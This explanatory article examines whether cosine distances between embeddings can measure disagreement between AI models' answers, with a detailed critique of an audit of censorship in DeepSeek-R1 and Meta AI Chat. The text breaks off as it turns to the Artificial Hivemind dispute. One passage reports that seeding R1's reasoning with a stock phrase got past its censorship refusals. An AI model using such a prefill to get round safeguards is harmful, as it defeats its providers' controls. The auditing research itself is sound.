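# Can embedding distances measure disagreement between AI models' answers?

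## What an embedding distance is and what it would have to measure

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text as a point in space, so that a program can compare it with other texts. The model that produces embeddings is called an encoder. To measure how far two language models (the systems behind chatbots) differ on a question, researchers often give both the same prompt, run both answers through one encoder, and take the distance between the two embeddings. The encoder is usually frozen, meaning that researchers use it as released, without training it for the task. They have used this method to look for hidden policies of AI companies, a loss of variety across models, and slanted or missing information.

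The technique is also an everyday tool. *Embedding Distance*, by Arize, a company that makes software for checking AI applications, calls it "the standard fuzzy-match check for free-text outputs" and suggests a similarity of 0.7 as a possible cut-off for "close enough". It is harder to say in what respect the texts are close, and the answer depends partly on how encoders learn where to place texts.

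### From a text to a vector

Most current encoders follow much the same steps. Google's encoder, described in *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026), first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, then gives each token a list of numbers that also depends on the tokens around it. An answer of 200 tokens therefore yields 200 lists, which pooling reduces to one. Gemini Embedding 2 takes their plain average and converts it to 3,072 numbers, which form the embedding (also called a vector). Alibaba's encoders, described in *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), instead add an end marker to the text and keep only the list for that marker.

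Pooling alone gives poor results. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) averaged the output of BERT, an earlier Google language model, and compared the resulting similarities with people's ratings of how related two sentences were. The rank correlation averaged 0.55 over seven datasets. An older method that gives every word one fixed vector reached 0.61. Training BERT on labelled pairs of sentences raised its correlation to 0.75.

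So the pairs do much of the work. In the usual scheme, called contrastive training, each example holds a query, a text that matches it and sometimes a "hard negative", a text that looks like a match and isn't one. The matches that belong to other queries serve as further negatives. Training adjusts the encoder to make this quantity small:

loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / ( e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ) ) ]

The term s⁺ is the similarity between the query and its match, each s⁻ is the similarity between the query and one negative, and τ, the temperature, is a small constant that sets how sharply the loss changes with the gap between similarities. Suppose the match scores 0.8, the only negative scores 0.6, and τ is 0.1. The fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If both similarities rise by 0.1, the loss does not change, because it depends only on the gap between them.

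Whoever assembles the training pairs decides what counts as a match. Zhang and colleagues, who had a language model generate about 150 million pairs, matched each query with a relevant document. But two documents can be relevant to the same query without agreeing. If the query is whether a city should charge cars for entering the centre, an essay in favour and an essay against are both relevant. Training on such pairs would pull both essays towards the question, and so very likely towards each other.

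Training can push contradictory sentences apart. *SimCSE* (2021) used collections in which people had written, for a given sentence, one sentence that must be true, one that might be true and one that is definitely false. Using the false sentences as hard negatives pushed contradictions apart and raised the encoder's score on a similarity benchmark from 84.9 to 86.2. Reimers and Gurevych tested their encoders on a collection of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, which defines similarity differently. Two arguments count as similar only if they make similar claims for similar reasons. The smaller encoder's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.74 when it had trained on all three topics, and 0.51 when it had trained on two and was tested on the third.

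### Cosine similarity and cosine distance

To compare two vectors a and b, researchers mostly use the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

cosine distance = 1 − cosine similarity

The product a · b is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching numbers, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For a = (2, 1, 2) and b = (1, 2, 2), the product is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and both lengths are 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or 0.889, and the distance is 0.111. Doubling every number in a doesn't change the similarity or the distance, because the angle between the vectors stays the same.

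Take a third vector, c = (2, 2, 1). Its distance from a is also 0.111, although c differs from a in its second and third numbers and b differs from a in its first and second. The distance measures how far apart two vectors are, but not the direction in which they differ. Nobody can recover that direction by eye from 3,072 numbers either. *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions* (Fang, Nguyen and Oberski, 2022) points out that the individual dimensions of an embedding have no meaning given in advance, so no one can look up the coordinate for "is in favour".

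LangChain is an open-source toolkit for building applications on language models. Its documentation page *Pairwise embedding distance* compares "Seattle is hot in June" with "Seattle is cool in June" and gives a distance of 0.097. Replacing "hot" with "warm" gives 0.038. On an ordinary reading both pairs conflict, since a city that is cool in June is neither hot nor warm then. Yet the first distance is about two and a half times the second, and a reader who saw only the distances could not tell that either pair conflicts. The larger distance may reflect that "hot" is further from "cool" than "warm" is, but that difference doesn't determine whether both sentences in a pair can be true.

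The Seattle figures are unreliable. LangChain's *Embedding Distance*, a neighbouring page, gives the same scores to the last digit for "I shall go" against "I shan't go" (0.097) and "I shall go" against "I will go" (0.038), so somebody probably copied them from one page to the other. In the JavaScript documentation, *Embedding Distance* repeats the scores for the "I shall go" pairs, but *Pairwise Embedding Distance* gives different scores for Seattle, 0.0363 for hot against cool and 0.0366 for warm against cool. If those scores are correct and both JavaScript pages used the same encoder, then two conflicting weather reports are slightly closer together than "I shall go" and "I will go", which mean the same. Four toy sentences are weak evidence, but they do show how little one can conclude from a distance alone.

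### Five ways for two answers to differ

Suppose someone asks two models whether a city should charge cars for entering the centre, and the first replies: "Yes, the city should bring in the charge. It would cut traffic by about a fifth and raise money for buses, and it would cost low-income drivers the most." The table gives five invented replies from the second model, each differing from the first model's reply in one respect.

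| What changes | The second model's answer | Can a reader accept both answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Yes, the city should bring in the night bus. It would cut drink-driving by about a fifth and raise money for repairs, and it would help low-income workers the most. | Yes |
| Stance | No, the city should not bring in the charge. It would cut traffic by about a fifth and raise money for buses, and it would cost low-income drivers the most. | No |
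| Framing | Yes, the city should bring in the charge. It would free the streets of about a fifth of their traffic and give the buses money they have long needed, though it would cost low-income drivers the most. | Yes |
| Omission | Yes, the city should bring in the charge. It would cut traffic by about a fifth and raise money for buses. | Yes |
| Style and length | Good question! On balance, yes: the city should go ahead and bring in the charge. First, it would cut traffic by about a fifth. Second, it would raise money for buses. Do bear in mind, though, that it would cost low-income drivers the most. | Yes |

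All five are cases of divergence, meaning any difference between two answers to the same prompt. Only the stance row is disagreement, where the answers assert or endorse things that nobody could accept together. A factual conflict would also count as disagreement, for example if the second model had put the cut in traffic at one per cent. The stance row is among the smallest edits in the table, changing "Yes" to "No" and adding a "not". The style row rearranges the whole answer without committing the model to anything new. A measure that grew with the amount of rewriting would therefore wrongly rank the style row as the greater disagreement. Experiments are needed to show whether encoders behave this way.

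The other rows matter too. Someone who reads only the answer in the omission row never learns who pays most, and for a researcher looking for slant, that omission may be the entire finding.

Real answers rarely differ in only one respect. A model that declines to take a side will probably also write less, leave out some of the facts and adopt a more guarded tone, and the cosine distance combines all these differences into one number.

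### Why do without a judge

An alternative to embedding distance is to have people read the answers. People are slow and expensive, so many evaluators now use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare texts. A judge-free metric is a score that needs neither people nor an LLM judge. The main arguments for using one are lower cost and repeatability.

*Matter to Mechanism* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants in materials and battery science, uses no LLM judges in its six core metrics. Judging its 2,645 hypotheses with a language model would cost roughly $150 to $400 a run, while its fixed code finishes in under 90 seconds on an ordinary processor. Embeddings also save time when many texts have to be compared with one another, because each text is embedded only once, whereas a judge that reads answers two at a time has to run on every pair. Ten thousand sentences make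 about 50 million pairs. According to Reimers and Gurevych, finding the closest pair takes about 65 hours with a network that reads both sentences of each pair together, and about five seconds with one that compares embeddings.

A judge model's scores can vary when it evaluates the same answers again. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had one judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, score 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals were narrow compared with the full spread of the models' scores, so the judge could tell good models from bad ones, but they were about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. Judges also have biases that repeated scoring does not remove. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) cites an estimate of 5 to 15 percentage points for position bias, the tendency to favour an answer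 because of where it appears in the prompt, and *CDRRM* (2026) mentions that judges are also sensitive to how wordy an answer is.

A frozen encoder running on the researcher's own machine gives the same distance for the same two texts every time. A hosted encoder is a little less dependable, since its provider can change or withdraw it. *Matter to Mechanism* gives another reason to use fixed metrics, which is that people can inspect them and see why a system scored badly. That reason applies less well to embeddings, because a bad score is a single number computed from thousands of others that people can't interpret. In a footnote about its own tool, LangChain says that embedding distances often do better than older comparisons of character strings but tend to be less reliable than asking a language model directly.

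An embedding distance can also be repeatable without being correct. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) called a measure reliable when two attempts to measure the same trait by maximally similar methods agree, and valid when two attempts by maximally different methods agree. Two runs of a frozen encoder are about as similar as two methods can be, so getting the same distance both times is evidence of reliability but not of validity.

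### Three tests of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property that its users say it measures. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out the idea for cases where there is no accepted measure to compare the score with. In the paper's hypothetical example, scores on a test, X, correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might be more upset by failing. In the example, X also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which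 makes the ambition explanation hard to maintain.

A cosine distance of 0.2 between two answers is a fact about two vectors. "These models disagree" is an interpretation of that fact, and so is "this company has instructed its model to avoid the subject". A researcher who uses large distances only to pick out pairs for a person to read just has to show that those pairs usually turn out to be interesting, whatever the distance measures. Claiming that the models disagree, or that a company caused the difference, requires stronger evidence.

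Fang and colleagues applied this framework to embeddings in 2022. They treated an embedding as an attempt to measure a person's understanding of a text, and built a set of 5,436 survey questions to test several encoders. The results were good only in some cases, and they concluded that researchers should examine validity before using embeddings for a particular purpose. Validity is also a concern in AI evaluation more broadly. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, and found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

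The framework gives three tests for embedding distances. The first is whether they agree with independent measures, which psychologists call convergent validity. If distance measures disagreement, it should be larger for pairs of answers that human readers mark as conflicting. Agreement with a second encoder trained on similar pairs adds little evidence, and agreement with an LLM judge adds less than it might seem to, given the evidence that judges share blind spots. The human readers also have to rate disagreement rather than general similarity. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) reports rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86 for six encoders against human ratings of general similarity on a standard set of sentence pairs. This supports using encoders to measure similarity but doesn't test whether they measure disagreement, because two sentences can be closely related and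 contradict each other.

Human ratings are also open to question. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. They doubt that this rating is better evidence than the test it is supposed to check. When two measures disagree, the correlation alone cannot show which is wrong, or whether the concept itself needs revising.

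A distance must also stay the same when something irrelevant changes. This second requirement is called discriminant validity, and Campbell and Fiske insisted on it because a measure can fail by correlating too highly with things it isn't meant to measure. Their classic example is a test of "social intelligence" that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, no better than they did with parts of a test of general mental alertness, so they gave no reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability. More recently, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a similar problem with the general "capabilities" that researchers extract statistically from many benchmark scores, which often turn out to be stand-ins for model size. Size is then a confound, another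 factor that changes the score and can be mistaken for the effect under study.

In the congestion charge example, the test requires the stance row to be clearly further from the original answer than the style row is. In a study of framing, the framing row must stand out from the style row instead, which is difficult because framing and style are both expressed through word choice. Campbell and Fiske recognized that what counts as signal and what counts as nuisance depends on the investigator's purpose. Whatever the purpose, the investigator needs to decide which is which before looking at the distances.

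The third test is whether the distance has a meaningful zero point. A ranking doesn't need one. If larger distances mean more difference, a researcher can say that models A and B differ more than A and C do. But to say that A and B disagree at all, the researcher has to know what distance to expect when they don't. That distance is usually above zero, because only vectors that point in exactly the same direction are at distance zero, and two models hardly ever write the same text. Even a single model usually words its answer differently when asked the same question twice.

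The far end of the scale is no more natural, because unrelated texts can have a cosine similarity well above 0. *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (2026), a study of conversation, checked its encoder on 78 short phrases and found an average similarity of 0.861 between a phrase and its paraphrase, and 0.654 between a phrase and an unrelated one. As distances these are 0.139 and 0.346, a difference of only about 0.21. The training loss helps explain this, because it depends on the gaps between similarities and not on their level, so nothing in it directly holds unrelated texts at a similarity of 0. The level also varies with the encoder. In Tacheny's comparison, a cosine of 0.8 went with an average human rating of 0.763 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for one encoder and 0.189 for another.

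The remedy is a null distribution, the spread of scores to expect if the effect under study were absent. A researcher could ask model A the congestion charge question fifty times, measure the distances among its answers, and do the same for model B. Suppose the average distance between A's answers and B's is 0.15. If each model's own answers are also 0.15 apart on average, that distance is no evidence that the models differ. If each model's answers stay within 0.03 of one another, the two models do answer differently, though perhaps only in tone. Of the 445 benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

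## Looking for hidden provider policies in DeepSeek-R1 and Meta AI

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, journalists soon found that it avoided questions about Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. Other reports said that Meta's assistant declined political questions and that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, avoided unflattering material about people connected with its owner. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) tried to measure such behaviour. They use "proprietary alignment" to mean limits that a provider puts on a model for its own purposes, either in training or in the software around it.

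There is no agreed neutral answer to compare a model's answers with, so the audit compares them with answers from other companies' models, assuming those models don't share the provider's private rules. If R1 follows a rule about Taiwan that Claude and Mistral don't have, its answers on Taiwan should be further from theirs than Claude's and Mistral's are from each other.

### The deviation score

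For each question, the audit takes the cosine distance between the target model's answer and each other model's answer, and averages those distances. The deviation score is the average over all questions:

δ(q, M) = average cosine distance between M's answer to q and the other models' answers to q

D(M) = average of δ(q, M) over all questions q

The comparison figure is the average distance among the peers, excluding the target. A made-up example has a target T, two peers A and B, and four questions.

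| Question | T to A | T to B | T's score | A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

T scores 0.05 on average and the peers 0.02. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the scores behind them vary equally, divides the gap by its standard error:

t = (0.05 − 0.02) / √(0.000467/4 + 0.000067/4) = 2.6

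The numbers 0.000467 and 0.000067 are the variances of the last two columns, and 4 is the number of questions. If T were no further out than its peers, a t this large would occur about 3% of the time, which is below the usual 5% limit, so T would count as deviating in the audit. With the same averages and variances over 100 questions, t would be 13, because more questions strengthen the evidence for a gap without making the gap larger.

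### What the audit found

The study used eight models. Five were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Command R+, Jamba 1.5 Large, Mistral Large and Meta's openly released Llama 4 Maverick. The sixth was Meta's chatbot, Meta AI Chat, which runs on Llama 4. The other two were both DeepSeek-R1, one accessed through DeepSeek's own service and the other through a copy hosted on AWS, Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions, 100 on sensitive Chinese topics, 100 on sensitive US topics and 50 about Meta. It was prompted to write adversarial questions that might bring out censorship or refusal.

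Each model answered each question once, so the study cannot measure how far apart the same model's repeated answers would be. The distances among the peers partly make up for this, since they reflect ordinary variation in wording as well as differences between models.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum embedded the answers with INSTRUCTOR, an encoder that reads a short instruction along with the text. *Relative Bias* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2025), an earlier version of the audit, gives the example "Represent the input sentence for detecting political censorship or avoidance". On the China questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.0561 and its peers 0.0227, a gap far too large to be chance (t = 14.87). On the US questions, they scored 0.0296 and 0.0278, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.08). Meta AI Chat scored 0.0520 on the questions about Meta, against 0.0272 for its peers. Three other encoders, none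 of which takes an instruction about censorship, led to the same three conclusions.

The US questions are a useful control, because if R1 simply wrote in an unusual way, it should have stood out on them too. But R1 also had raised scores on the questions about censorship at Meta, which have nothing to do with China. Perhaps the subject of censorship is enough to change its answers, but the study doesn't look into this.

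Better evidence comes from the two copies of R1. The AWS copy scored 0.0286 on the China questions, about half the score of DeepSeek's own service, while the two scored close to each other on the US questions. Similarly, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.0303 on the Meta questions, while Meta AI Chat scored 0.0520. A difference in architecture or basic training can't easily explain a gap between two copies of one model. In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, a study of 30 models, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) make a related distinction. They attribute differences between models with the same base weights to tuning, but report differences between vendors without making causal claims. By that standard, the gap between the two copies of R1 is stronger evidence than R1's distance from Claude or Mistral, provided that both services run the same weights, which an outsider can't check.

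The contrast still doesn't show whether the policy is in the model's weights or in the service around it. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) intercepted the traffic between a browser and five Chinese chat services in March 2025. DeepSeek's service, then running the company's V3 model, blocked 28 of 80 sensitive English queries at least once in five attempts. Sometimes it blocked the query before the model had written anything, and sometimes it replaced a partly written answer with a stock message. Filters like these would not come with the weights if another host ran the model. But Arbabi and Kerschbaum collected R1's answers through DeepSeek's API, where the filters may differ from those on the website.

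*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the censorship persists when people run R1 privately, which is evidence that it is also in the weights themselves. The team tested R1 on 2,880 questions covering 96 subjects that are sensitive in China, and in 66 of the subjects it gave a censored answer every time. This is hard to reconcile with the ordinary answers from the AWS copy. R1's censored answers usually skip the written reasoning that normally comes first, and when the team began that reasoning with a stock phrase, R1 gave full answers to 97.86% of the prompts it had previously censored. One possible explanation is therefore that AWS's software always starts the reasoning, which might remove much of the censorship by accident. Neither study tests whether AWS did this.

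Arbabi and Kerschbaum also created a deviation on purpose by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek's own R1 service and from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. R1 supplied 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers. The deviation score on the China questions rose with R1's share, and the difference was already visible after one pass through the data. The score therefore rises as a model takes on R1's behaviour, but the experiment can't show which part of that behaviour matters, because the shares of short answers, stock phrases and official positions all rose together. A model fine-tuned on equally terse but uncensored answers would have been a useful control.

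### Every model in turn as the target

As a further check, the study repeated the test with each of the eight models as the target. The table shows each target's score, followed by the average distance among the other seven models, using INSTRUCTOR. An asterisk marks p below 0.05.

| Target | China questions | US questions | Meta questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, own service | 0.0561 / 0.0227* | 0.0296 / 0.0278 | 0.0340 / 0.0332 |
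| DeepSeek-R1, AWS | 0.0286 / 0.0318 | 0.0274 / 0.0285 | 0.0298 / 0.0346 |
| Meta AI Chat | 0.0287 / 0.0318 | 0.0330 / 0.0267* | 0.0520 / 0.0272* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0259 / 0.0327 | 0.0253 / 0.0292 | 0.0303 / 0.0344 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0285 / 0.0319 | 0.0327 / 0.0268* | 0.0318 / 0.0339 |
| Mistral Large | 0.0269 / 0.0324 | 0.0273 / 0.0286 | 0.0310 / 0.0342 |
| Command R+ | 0.0276 / 0.0322 | 0.0259 / 0.0291 | 0.0302 / 0.0345 |
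| Jamba 1.5 Large | 0.0259 / 0.0327 | 0.0248 / 0.0294 | 0.0282 / 0.0352 |

In the China and Meta columns, only the expected model deviates. In the US column, which was meant to be a control with no deviating models, Claude and Meta AI Chat both deviate.

To interpret the distance results, Arbabi and Kerschbaum had two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rate every answer from 1 (neutral) to 10 (fully censored). For each question they subtracted the peers' median rating from the target's rating, then took the median of those differences. On the China questions, R1 scored 6 points above its peers with one judge and 7 with the other. On the Meta questions, Meta AI Chat scored 2.75 and 2.5 points above its peers. On the US questions, neither judge found a significant difference for any model, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum conclude that Claude and Meta AI Chat had stood out because of their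 style. They recommend using embedding distance as a cheap screen and an LLM judge to confirm what the screen finds.

That division of labour is sensible, but the judges' verdict on the US questions is weaker than it looks, because a median doesn't reflect what happens in a minority of cases. If a model refused 40 of 100 questions and answered the other 60 just as its peers did, its median difference would be zero, while the average distance would rise.

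Based on the published figures, this could matter for Meta AI Chat. Dividing each gap by its t value gives a standard error of about 0.0011 for Claude and 0.0017 for Meta AI Chat, so Meta AI Chat's distances varied more from question to question. Claude's pattern looks like a steady difference in style, while a few refusals among ordinary answers could produce Meta AI Chat's. One reason for the audit was that Meta AI Chat reportedly avoids political questions, so someone should read its answers before calling the result a false alarm.

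Both results survive a strict correction for the number of tests. The table holds 24 tests, and the study reports roughly a hundred in all, without mentioning any correction. With 24 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 71%, though these tests overlap, so the true figure is different. The usual strict correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0005 for a hundred tests. Meta AI Chat's p-value on the US questions is 0.0002 and Claude's is far smaller, so the two models do answer these questions at a slightly greater distance from the rest.

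The problem is the hypothesis being tested, that the target is no further from its peers than they are from one another. Some model will always be the furthest out, and with enough questions the test will detect it. *Relative Bias* guarded against this by requiring the gap to exceed a margin of 2.81 times the standard deviation of the peers' average scores. For the China questions, the margin was 0.0035 and R1's gap was 0.0287. Applied to the US scores in the table, the same rule gives margins of 0.007 to 0.008 for Claude and Meta AI Chat. Their gaps are only about 0.006, so neither would have counted as deviating. Unfortunately, the 2026 version dropped the margin.

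Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, build a similar allowance into their test as an adjustable tolerance, along with a guarantee on the rate of false positives. They first choose a property, such as toxicity or translation quality, and then test whether a model has changed in that respect, so a significant result indicates which property changed.

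### Refusals, stock answers and length

R1's answers on China may be far from the other models' answers simply because some of them were stock refusals. A stock refusal contains none of the names, dates and events that the other models' answers share, so it will probably lie far from all of them. Arbabi and Kerschbaum don't report how many of R1's answers were refusals, or what the scores would be without them.

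The judges' ratings suggest that a large part of R1's answers were of this general kind. A median difference of 6 means that at least half of its answers rated 6 or more points above the peers' median, and on this scale 8 stands for propaganda and 9 and 10 for refusal or full censorship. Suppose that half of R1's answers were stock text and the other half were ordinary, lying 0.0227 from the peers like any other model's. Stock text at an average distance of 0.0895 would then produce the whole score:

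0.5 × 0.0227 + 0.5 × 0.0895 = 0.0561

The remaining answers need not be subtly slanted. This is only arithmetic, and the real mixture may be different, but the published scores don't rule this one out.

For an auditor checking whether a company restricts a topic, refusals are a real finding rather than an artefact. Refusal rates are also easy to understand and can be measured without an encoder. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) identified refusals using a list of keywords and a limit of 100 characters. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each, and found that DeepSeek refused about 36% of the Chinese-language prompts while GPT-4o refused none. To add anything, an embedding distance would need to detect something that a refusal count misses, such as a change in the facts or framing of the answers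 that models do give.

R1's answers do contain such changes. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors but other models answer. Only 2.7% of the censored answers were outright refusals. The other 97.3% were formulaic statements in China's favour. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for instance, R1 replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. That is outright disagreement with any answer that treats Taiwan's status as open. So some of R1's distance probably does reflect what it asserts, mixed in with the effect of refusals. (Researchers can also look for suppression inside one model, as Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, did by comparing R1's reasoning with its final answers.)

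Agreement between the encoder and the judges doesn't prove that the encoder detects slant either. The judges' scale gives refusals the highest scores, so a batch of refusals would raise both measures even if the encoder couldn't detect slant.

Differences in answer length could also affect the scores, because the audit doesn't match answers by length or adjust for it. Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models gave shorter answers on average even with refusals excluded. R1's normal score on US topics rules out a general habit of short answers as the explanation, but a model may well give shorter answers only on sensitive topics. Arbabi and Kerschbaum could test this with the answers they already have by dropping the refusals, cutting the remaining answers to a common length and scoring them again.

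### How the choice of peers sets the result

The deviation score measures how far a model's answers are from the majority's, so it depends on which models are in the pool. Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that most of their baseline models come from Western companies and that a pool of Eastern models could give different results. If seven of eight models repeated the official line on Taiwan, the eighth would get the high score. If the pool were split four and four, all eight might score about the same, so the audit would find nothing.

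A pool of Chinese models wouldn't be uniform either. In the study by Ablove and colleagues, Baidu's chat service blocked 59 of the 80 English queries at least once, and ByteDance's Doubao blocked three. Which of the two counted as the outlier would depend on the other models in the pool.

This method cannot detect restrictions that every model in the pool shares. Fortune (2026) describes how the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models. Its researchers, working from Australia, asked political questions about countries with strict speech laws, such as China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and about more permissive countries. American models sometimes behaved as if the strict countries' rules applied to users elsewhere. If every model in an audit did this to the same degree, none would deviate from the others. Naseh and colleagues had a similar problem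 when they looked for prompts that only R1 censors. In an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83%, often because the requests themselves were harmful.

One extreme model can also hide smaller differences among the others. When R1 is the target on the China questions, the peers' average distance from one another is 0.0227. When any other model is the target, R1 is among the peers and raises that figure to about 0.032, which makes every other target look unremarkable. Arbabi and Kerschbaum take the lack of further significant results as a sign that the pool is cohesive. But if R1 were removed, and if the other seven models all lie about equally far from it, Claude, Meta AI Chat and the AWS copy would each score about 0.024, against roughly 0.022 among the remaining models. They would then score slightly above their peers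 instead of below them. These gaps are tiny compared with R1's and might not be significant, but R1's presence is part of the reason no other model stands out on the China questions.

The same effect explains why the two versions of the audit report different peer averages on China, although R1's score is 0.0561 in both. *Relative Bias*, the earlier version, gives 0.0274, and the later version gives 0.0227. In the earlier version, each peer's score averaged seven distances, including its distance from R1. Averaging six distances of 0.0227 and one of 0.0561 gives 0.0275, so the change in method accounts for the difference almost exactly.

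### Placing models in a space by their answers

A deviation score reduces each model to one number. Hayden Helm, Carey Priebe and colleagues have developed a more general method, the data kernel perspective space, which gives each model a position. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) sets out the steps. Researchers put the same m questions to every model, several times each, embed the answers, and average the embeddings for each question. Model i then becomes a table of numbers, μᵢ, with one row per question. The distance between models i and k is

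Δ(i, k) = (1/√m) × ‖μᵢ − μₖ‖

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all the squared differences between the two tables. A technique called multidimensional scaling turns these distances into coordinates, much as one could draw a map from a chart of the distances between cities. On such a map, two models that are equally far from the majority can lie on opposite sides of it, and a deviation score would treat them as alike.

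A model's position is meaningful only if the researcher knows something about its neighbours. In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) therefore use models whose hidden property they know to train a classifier that recognizes it in new ones. In one experiment, they made 100 versions of a small Mistral model, each with its own system prompt (standing instructions that users don't see). Half of the prompts had an extra sentence telling the model to prefer natural, time-tested approaches when giving advice. In another, they gave 120 versions of a different Mistral model access to a fictional company's documents, and some versions could also read restricted files on finance or staff. In a third, they tried to identify models that had been fine-tuned on questions about politics and government.

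In all three experiments the classifier did better than chance, and the choice of questions made a large difference. In the documents experiment, with 80 labelled models, the error was close to zero after ten questions that the method had picked as informative. With questions it had picked as uninformative, the error was still above 10% after about twenty. The paper's theory explains why a few good questions can be enough. Let ρ be the share of possible questions on which the two groups of models don't differ. In the simplest case, the chance that even the best classifier can only guess after m random questions is at most ρᵐ, plus a term that shrinks as the number of labelled models grows. If ρ is 0.7 and there are ten questions, the first term is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. In the paper's simulations, extra questions couldn't make up for having too few labelled models.

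With labelled examples, an auditor wouldn't have to assume that an outlier has a hidden policy, but auditors of DeepSeek or Meta don't have them. Helm and colleagues could label their models because they had written the system prompts and chosen the documents themselves. Companies don't release matched sets of models with and without a secret rule. For Chinese censorship, the closest substitute is the group of Llama models that Arbabi and Kerschbaum fine-tuned on known shares of R1 answers. A classifier trained on those models would still learn whatever else R1's answers have in common, including their shortness.

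## The dispute over whether models all give the same answers

The audits of DeepSeek and Meta looked for one model whose answers differed from the others'. Researchers who study diversity worry instead that all models give much the same answer. Their evidence is a small distance between answers, so they have to decide how small it must be before two answers count as the same.

The best-known claim of this kind comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, the paper won the best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, in December 2025. In September 2026 a Stanford group published a reanalysis, partly of the same data, and concluded that the evidence doesn't establish the claim. Both groups used the same encoder and found much the same similarity among a single model's answers, but they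 disagree about what to compare that similarity with.

### The original measurements

Jiang and colleagues selected about 26,000 English requests with no single right answer from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and used 100 of them in their main experiments. These included requests for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth and for a short description of some iPhone cases. More than 70 models each answered every request 50 times, at settings that allow a fair amount of randomness in the wording. The researchers embedded the answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

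To see whether a model repeats itself, the researchers averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs among its 50 answers to a request. The average was above 0.8 (a distance below 0.2) in 79% of cases. To see whether different models give similar answers, they averaged over pairs with one answer from each of two models. These averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models reached 0.82. As a baseline, they paired answers at random from the whole collection, and those pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

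Some of the evidence can be seen in the answers without an encoder. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Both models come from one company, so it's more surprising that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used overlapping phrases when writing about iPhone cases.

The paper's first figure shows metaphors about time, 50 from each of 25 models. Jiang and colleagues reduced the 1,250 embeddings to two dimensions and saw "just two primary clusters", a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

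### Three baselines for one threshold

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that homogeneity is comparative, so a similarity of 0.8 means little until one knows how non-homogeneous answers would score. Jiang and colleagues gave them the answers of 43 openly released models, and Schaeffer's team used 50 of the original requests to build three null distributions.

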